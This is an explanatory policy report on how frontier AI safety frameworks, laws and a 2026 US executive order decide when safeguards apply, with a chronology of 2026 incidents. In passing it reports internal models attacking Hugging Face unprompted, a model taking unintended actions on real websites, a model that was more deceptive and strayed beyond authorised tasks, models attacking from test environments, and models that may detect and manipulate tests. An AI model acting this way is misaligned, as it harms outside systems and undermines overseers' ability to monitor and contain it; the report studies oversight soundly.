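OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented threat. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

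OpenAI's policy requires it to protect a High model against theft during development, and to have safeguards against misuse in place before giving outsiders access. If the model is rated High for hacking, the policy also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

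Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds for some of these risks, with proportionate requirements. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must secure the weights whether or not it plans a release. But the framework requires filters, monitoring and similar safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment". For automated research, it requires these safeguards for high-risk internal use too.

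Google's testing rules also centre on release. Google assesses a new model against the critical levels before first deploying it externally. It can release the model to a small group of trusted testers without this assessment if it judges that even a model above the threshold would pose an acceptable risk. Google also checks models during development, so its staff would probably know if a model had become very good at hacking, but the framework doesn't require the full assessment before staff use the model.

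On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the next month, covers the capability assessments and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

One of Anthropic's four thresholds depends on use as well as capability. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting effects. The same model could therefore be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it when running experiments inside Anthropic. The company expects this risk to appear first within AI companies, where a model could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence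 about their safety.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise. Its models would meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. They would also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic has also promised to publish analyses of some internally deployed models. It must do so within 30 days of deciding that a model poses a significantly higher risk of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The public might not learn about the risk until weeks after staff had started using the model. Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis of a model that was only better at hacking.

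| Company | What fires the trigger | Before outside release | For internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Safeguards against misuse for High biology or hacking ability | Weight security at High; safeguards throughout development at Critical |
| Google | Critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated research, plus some lower levels | Safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Weight security; other safeguards mainly for high-risk use linked to automated research or misalignment |
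| Anthropic | Known or novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage risk, automated research | Filters and access controls for weapons-related abilities | Public analysis within 30 days for some higher-risk models; close monitoring once research is automated |

### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, the day after OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company added. Before the summer, it had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools. It now monitored all such training and testing for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra it also monitored all other tool use.

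Automated monitors check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

Read literally, the 2025 framework called for a complete halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still planning the update. In OpenAI's defence, "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model is Critical. By the time OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, it had described the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release.

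The capability trigger changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI decided for itself which work to stop. The two-week pause in training followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it was triggered by realised harm rather than a capability. OpenAI kept one large training run on hold until 28 August while it set stricter safety and security requirements.

### Exceptions for competition

All three developers let competitors' behaviour affect their precautions. OpenAI can reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the reduction publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. Google considers which capabilities and safeguards other public models already have when it decides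 whether a release is acceptable.

Anthropic's original policy was stricter than its current one. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to delay a model that can automate AI research only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It may pause in other cases but does not promise to.

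These exceptions are reasonable because withholding a capability that attackers can get elsewhere prevents little harm, and a developer that stops alone may let less careful companies take its place. But if every developer measures its risk against the others', one careless release can lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's requirement that it stay more protective than the competitor limits this effect but doesn't prevent it. A law could avoid the problem among the companies it covers by binding them all at once. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

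### How common are these promises?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve policies companies had published by December 2025. Another eight companies had promised to publish one.

| Element | Policies that included it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
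| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |

METR recorded whether each policy contained a promise, but not how firm the promise was. Its figures also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. METR listed hacking among the threats covered by the earlier version, but the current one has no hacking threshold.

### A release stopped by a model's behaviour

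OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

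Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the Critical level for hacking, so capability alone did not determine which model the public got. A capability test pushes a model to do its best at a dangerous task, while an alignment test checks whether it does something harmful or forbidden without being asked. A model that is very good at hacking but reliably follows its instructions may be safer to release, with filters against misuse, than a slightly weaker one that ignores its instructions.

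Behaviour can therefore serve as a trigger alongside capability. Google's policy already uses it in one case. When a model reaches the lower threshold for misalignment, Google can accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. However, Anthropic warns that models may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

### Three laws that start with compute

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use compute to identify the most advanced models. Developers can meet the EU act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how these laws treat models that companies use only internally. The table combines the paper's findings with the laws' main thresholds.

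| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties | Same as California |
| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU count as evidence of wide reach | None | None |
| Capability thresholds | Set by the developer, within limits | Set by the developer | Set by the developer |
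| At release | Detailed model report for the regulator | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Internal use | Probably covered, but with less detailed reporting | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
| Incident reports | Required throughout the model's life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
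| How the regulator identifies developers | Developers notify the Commission | No registration | Registration, renewed every two years |

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. None of the three requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market. The developer can argue that the model is less dangerous than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results, the tools it can use and its number of users. The figure of 10,000 business users is a deployment-based criterion in a law that otherwise starts with compute. It could lead the Commission to designate a widely used model that took relatively little compute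 to train.

The rules use compute to determine which developers they cover, and capability to determine much of what those developers must do. The EU code requires a company to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The company may add other measures, such as the model's behavioural tendencies. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. Neither the EU code nor California's law specifies exactly where developers must set their thresholds.

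The laws can still make companies consider risks that their own policies leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU's category of systemic risk, has tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is among the three tracked categories in the company's Preparedness Framework.

California and New York also partly settle what "release" means by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. The invented developer in the first section gave twenty partners access on 16 March, so it would have had to publish its transparency report by that date rather than by the public launch on 1 June. Its staff began using the model on 9 February, but the law would have required it to review its risk assessments before then only if their use was "extensive".

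### Why compute is a poor substitute for danger

Lawmakers like to use compute as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins and verify it from their records. With a capability threshold, officials would have to decide which tests count and who should run them, and developers might not know until after training whether the law covered them.

Compute becomes a less accurate guide to danger as training methods improve. In an example in its safety policy, Anthropic assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁶ a year later, and a model with it would soon fall below the threshold in California and New York. After a little over three years, the model would also fall below the EU threshold, although the capability would be just as dangerous and more people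 could afford to build it.

If the computing power used for training tripled each year, a growing number of ordinary models would exceed the threshold. A developer that used 10²⁵ operations this year would pass 10²⁶ in just over two years, even if its models were then far behind the best. Raising the threshold would exempt such developers but miss more small, efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

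*The LLM Mirage* (2026) disputes the assumption that national-security risk grows with the compute used to train large language models. An adversary with the right data can build a specialised system for a military task on widely available hardware. A training-compute threshold would miss such a system even if the threshold worked perfectly for chatbots. It also misses gains that come from outside the model, such as those from better tools.

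These errors are tolerable if developers whose models cross the threshold only have to run tests and report the results, because the burden of including a harmless model is then fairly small. The errors would be much harder to justify if every model above 10²⁶ operations needed government permission, or if everyone assumed that a model below the threshold was safe.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

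In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead using a characteristic of the company as the trigger, such as spending $1 billion or more a year on AI research and development. The law could then govern how a covered company protected its weights, tested its models and used them internally, regardless of how much compute each model took.

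A company-based rule suits companies that build many related models. Under a model-based rule, a developer may have to decide whether each new version needs a new assessment. A company-based rule could instead require a good testing process that covers all of them. It could also exempt a small start-up that trained one large but unremarkable model.

California and New York apply their strictest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor trigger for rules on internal use of AI, because it comes mostly from sales. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, build an exceptionally capable model and sell nothing. It would meet the compute threshold but avoid the duties for large developers, including the quarterly summaries of internal risk, whereas a test based on spending would cover it.

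A spending test would miss a small company that copied a dangerous model cheaply, or a group that removed the safeguards from an open-weight one. The test is therefore best suited to the risks of being the first to develop a capability, such as theft and accidents during development. Capability tests and defensive work are still needed for risks that arise as the technology spreads.

### The models that nobody outside can see

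Rules tied to release can miss a developer's strongest models while it keeps them in-house. Internal use may also involve fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to access private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer using the same model through a website has none of these powers.

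European law probably covers much of this internal use. The AI Act applies when a developer puts a system into service for its "own use", and a model built into such a system should count as on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper conclude that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. These boundaries were untested when they wrote in January 2026. Even if their reading is right, a developer has to submit detailed model reports only if it places the model on the market, so for a purely internal model the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's procedures.

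California and New York deal with internal use more directly, but neither defines "extensive" use. It could depend on the number of staff, the hours of use, or how much important work relies on the model. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further on the company's code and give it new tools every week. By March the model may be much better at navigating the company's systems, but the company may have classed each change as too small to report. The next quarterly summary would cover the risk, but without the underlying test data.

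Regulators also have trouble learning what to ask about. Users' complaints, researchers' tests and press reports provide evidence about public models, but there may be none about internal ones. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's control.

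New York's registration requirement shows which companies build such models, but not which models they have. California instead protects employees who report concerns, if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. Their reports could reveal a hidden model, but only if an employee recognised the problem and was willing to risk their career.

By the autumn of 2026, internal models had affected outside systems on several occasions. In the Hugging Face case, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so for this risk the models were more dangerous inside OpenAI than they would have been in customers'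 hands.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models much more powerful than those available to the public, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees doubted that the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. These employees' views, relayed by a news outlet, are weak evidence of how dangerous any particular model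 is. They are better evidence that a developer may find its strongest model too risky to sell but useful enough to keep.

If the main duties apply only at release, a developer can avoid them by keeping the model to itself. It would still have a strong incentive to use the model, because better AI can help it build the next model faster. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

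Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a badly designed rule for internal use could burden legitimate research. Researchers need unrestricted models to find out what an attacker could do, and a small experiment shouldn't require the same paperwork as giving a model control of a data centre. But a company can monitor a model's actions, limit its network access and report serious incidents without asking a regulator to approve every experiment.

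OpenAI has moved towards rules that apply even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI regards a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term goal because nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for AI.

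### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

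A large jump in capability combined with a particular internal use would trigger the wait, even if the company had no plans to release the model. The wait would give evaluators time to look for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment before the model could influence its successor. If a model had learned to hide its mistakes, for example, researchers might discover this before it wrote the next model's training code or safety tests.

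The rule would usually delay the next model by less than the length of the wait, because the company could continue working with its older model:

Delay = length of wait × (1 − development time with the new model ÷ development time with the old model)

This assumes that the wait is shorter than the development time with the old model. If development would take six months with the old model and the wait is three, the company would complete half the work during the wait and the rest with the new model's help.

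| Development time with the new model's help | Development time with the wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. Waiting delays research only a little when the new model is slightly better at AI research, but much more when the model would make progress dramatically faster, which is also when evaluators are most likely to need the time.

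The definition of "much stronger" would be the hardest part to write. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a company could make several small improvements and never trigger a wait. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that completed a full review.

Slower research is a drawback because the same models can help with medicine, computer security and making AI safer. A company might also lose part of its lead over foreign developers not covered by the law. Open-weight models were about five to seven months behind in hacking during 2026, so a delay of two and a half months could use up a third to a half of that lead. Anthropic warns in its safety policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. A national law would solve this problem only within one country. OpenAI supports compatible international standards for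 deciding when development should slow or stop, which would help if the main AI powers adopted them.

Companies may also object to revealing their secrets. Evaluators and officials might need to see unreleased models, training methods and security arrangements, and each additional person with access could leak them. Confidentiality rules can reduce this risk. Under Anthropic's existing plan for outside review, reviewers may not disclose trade secrets but may publish their disagreements with the company. However, the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information.

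David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a leading company was seeking rules that would benefit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers, and Anthropic would have influence over rules based on its own proposal. The criticism applies less well to the waiting period, which would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models and let others catch up. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and not letting companies choose their own evaluators.

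### Using several triggers together

A workable system would use compute to decide who must test, capability to decide which safeguards they need, and deployment to decide what they must monitor. The Frontier Model Forum recommends compute as a first filter, and all three laws use it in roughly that way. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, which covers the whole company, could complement it. METR and Karnofsky developed the case for tying safeguards to capability, and the leading developers have adopted this approach in different forms. Goemans and colleagues recommend continued monitoring after release.

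Internal use should be a separate stage in this sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during staff use, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. For outside users, it adds protection against misuse and against misaligned behaviour at scale.

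| Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Large training run or high research spending | Notify the government, plan tests and contain the model |
| Dangerous capability in a test | Secure the weights, strengthen containment and decide who may have access |
| Start of significant internal use | Complete alignment tests and monitor what the model does |
| Much stronger model ready to help build its successor | Wait while outside evaluators examine it |
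| Outside access | Block misuse, monitor accounts and report incidents |
| Very wide use | Audit effects on consumers and essential services |

The government would know about the hypothetical developer's model before training finished on 12 January. The successful hacking test on 26 January would require stronger containment and security for the model's weights, though not necessarily a ban on release. The developer would have to finish alignment tests before staff began using the model on 9 February, and have filters against misuse ready for the partners on 16 March. If the tests took longer than planned, those dates would move.

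The sequence still depends on someone checking the results. Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in California's or New York's law for verifying a company's account of its internal risks. A regulator could start by choosing one model without notice in each reporting period, asking for the underlying data, and having outside testers repeat the most important tests.

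## What happened when the US government acted on capability in 2026?

Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI models when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the Trump administration had spent fifteen months removing federal constraints on AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the White House's change of course to new models that could find software flaws very quickly. The public could not use Mythos Preview, so officials were reacting to what a model could do rather than to its release. They could act either through voluntary agreements with developers or through powers Congress had granted for other purposes.

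### Testing agreements and a shelved draft

On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block.

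CAISI had no authority to restrict a model, whatever it found, and outsiders could not easily learn its findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Reuters reporters Rozen, Acharya and Shakil noted that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the department's website.

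White House officials disagreed about whether to go further. Colleagues of Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had to walk back his suggestion of safety reviews like an "FDA for AI", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Later in May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, heise's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models* reports. The draft would have set up 90 days of voluntary vetting before release, according to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*. Traders Union is a weak source, but the policy writer Anton Leicht gives a compatible account in *Locked Down*, writing that the presidential adviser David Sacks fought the first version and won only a short delay and a shorter review.

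### Reading Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create three things:

- a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models"
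- a way for developers to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- a way for developers and the government to choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress.

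The order therefore combines a capability trigger with trusted access. The benchmark determines which models it covers, including models still under development, and selected defenders get early access to any model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had already built trusted-access programmes. The order added the government as the first recipient and gave officials a part in choosing the others.

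The timing of the government's access still depends on deployment, because the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners. The Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead described them as coming before public release. The hypothetical developer in the first section gave its model to staff on 9 February and to partners on 16 March, and planned a public release on 1 June. Under the order's wording, the government's access could begin on 14 February. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, it would begin on 2 May, when partners would have been using the model for nearly seven weeks.

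In both cases, the developer's staff would have the model before the government did. The order counts the access period back from the release date, so the period would never start for a model that a developer planned to keep entirely to itself. The developer could still ask whether that model met the threshold.

The order's threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below it. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days, and it gives them no new power to delay a release. A developer that disagreed with the NSA's assessment could not use the order to challenge it in court, because the final section rules out any enforceable right. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, that 30 days may be too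 short to find some risks, and that the order came with no new funding.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used a much older power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

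Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* relays reports that the government acted because researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had got Fable 5 to perform security tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the directive. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the directive was a last resort after the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat.

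Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the shutdown. If other models could do the same things, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used one of them instead. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The public case for the shutdown was still weak, though officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish.

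The order's capability benchmark played no part in this, because it was not due until August. Officials were worried about a capability, but they acted when someone reported that the safeguards on a public model had failed. Developers could plan for such a trigger if the government defined how bad a failure had to be. A bypass that works once on an easy task is much less serious than one that reliably gives any user a working exploit.

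On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the more restricted version, stayed offline for another five days. This order makes sense if the aim was to give defenders a head start, though it seems backwards if the aim was to keep the most dangerous model out of use. The head start lasted only five days, and the directive had cut defenders off from Mythos 5 for the two weeks before that.

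When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council objects that the two sides negotiated in private, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment. It also considers export controls a poor fit because they normally target a particular use, such as building a weapon, whereas this directive covered anything a foreign national might do with the models.

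### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 returned, but gave access to only about 20 customers. OpenAI said that the government had asked for a limited preview, and that OpenAI had told officials about the customers' participation. The Associated Press reported that the customers also needed the administration's approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, so the government was more cautious than OpenAI's safety policy required.

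The restriction was brief. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

| Restriction | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 unavailable to everyone | 12 June | 26 June, for selected defenders | 14 days |
| Fable 5 unavailable to everyone | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
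| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 customers | 26 June | 8 July, when the government reportedly approved a broad launch | 12 days |

Control over the partner lists seems to have lasted longer. In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that officials now decided which organisations could use the restricted models in Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Leicht also writes that the government stopped Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing. The executive order describes only collaboration on choosing partners, and none of the official documents from that summer describes a government veto. The reports are plausible, but they rest mainly on anonymous sources.

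The voluntary framework that could settle the question remained secret. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Big companies had read it, while open-source developers largely had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

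### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The part of the order most likely to help defenders got less attention. It required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July with the NSA, the civilian cyberdefence agency CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws to avoid duplicate work, check which flaws were real, and decide which to fix first.

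These are some of the jobs that slowed Glasswing. A shared list could keep a volunteer maintainer from receiving the same report three times. It could also rank a dangerous flaw in hospital software above a harmless one in a video game.

But even if reports are sorted faster, maintainers still have to write the patches. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and warned that a central collection of sensitive data could attract attackers. Companies may also be deterred from sharing information because a court might later order them to hand it over, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. To do more than collect reports, the clearinghouse will need secure storage, legal protection for participants and money for maintainers.

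### Britain loses its place, briefly

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose simulated networks supplied much of the best public evidence on models' hacking ability, had been testing leading models before release under voluntary arrangements. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior US official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official added that the developers were American companies.

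Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. In its announcement, Anthropic confirmed that only "a set of U.S. organizations" had access and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

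On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. According to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. AISI published results for two OpenAI models on 1 December and for Claude Mythos 5 a week later, so cooperation evidently survived the dispute.

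The argument for securing your own systems first is reasonable, but it is a weak reason to keep a model from a government testing institute, because British tests don't prevent American agencies from running theirs at the same time. A better reason for caution, which Leicht mentions, is that Anthropic's models had launched attacks from inside AISI's testing environments. That would justify stricter containment rules for every tester, including American ones.

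Excluding allies also has drawbacks for the US. An American hospital and a British one may run the same software, so both can benefit when AISI or a British company finds a flaw early. European governments had been asking for access to Mythos for their own security testing since at least May. The longer they wait, the more reason they have to rely on open-weight models, and most of the best ones are Chinese.

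### An accord with dates but no threshold

By the autumn, the White House was also acting through a separate accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed in September. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter about a week later.

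In December, the companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

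These duties begin on a fixed date for every company that has signed, regardless of what its models can do. That makes them easy to plan for, and they cover internal models as well as public ones if the auditors get to see both. But a company whose model becomes dangerous in December has the same deadlines as one whose model doesn't. The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

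The testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes the concern this raised about the centre's independence. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, the body best placed to check political decisions with technical evidence had become less independent of the politicians making them.

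### The cryptography findings

The clearest test of capability without deployment came on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the new US encryption standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

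AI had also led to discoveries, still unpublished, about the encryption people use today. US officials responded that week by urging a faster switch to newer methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

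The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies gave a narrower account in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, which announced no pause. They said they had told the government about the weaknesses, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

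A rule tied to release or to the number of users would not have covered any of this. The executive order's 30-day access period would also not have covered it, unless the companies had been planning to give the models to partners. Restricting the models solves only part of the problem, because the most dangerous thing they produced was information. Developers therefore have to protect such a finding as carefully as they protect a model's weights, from the day they realise what it is.

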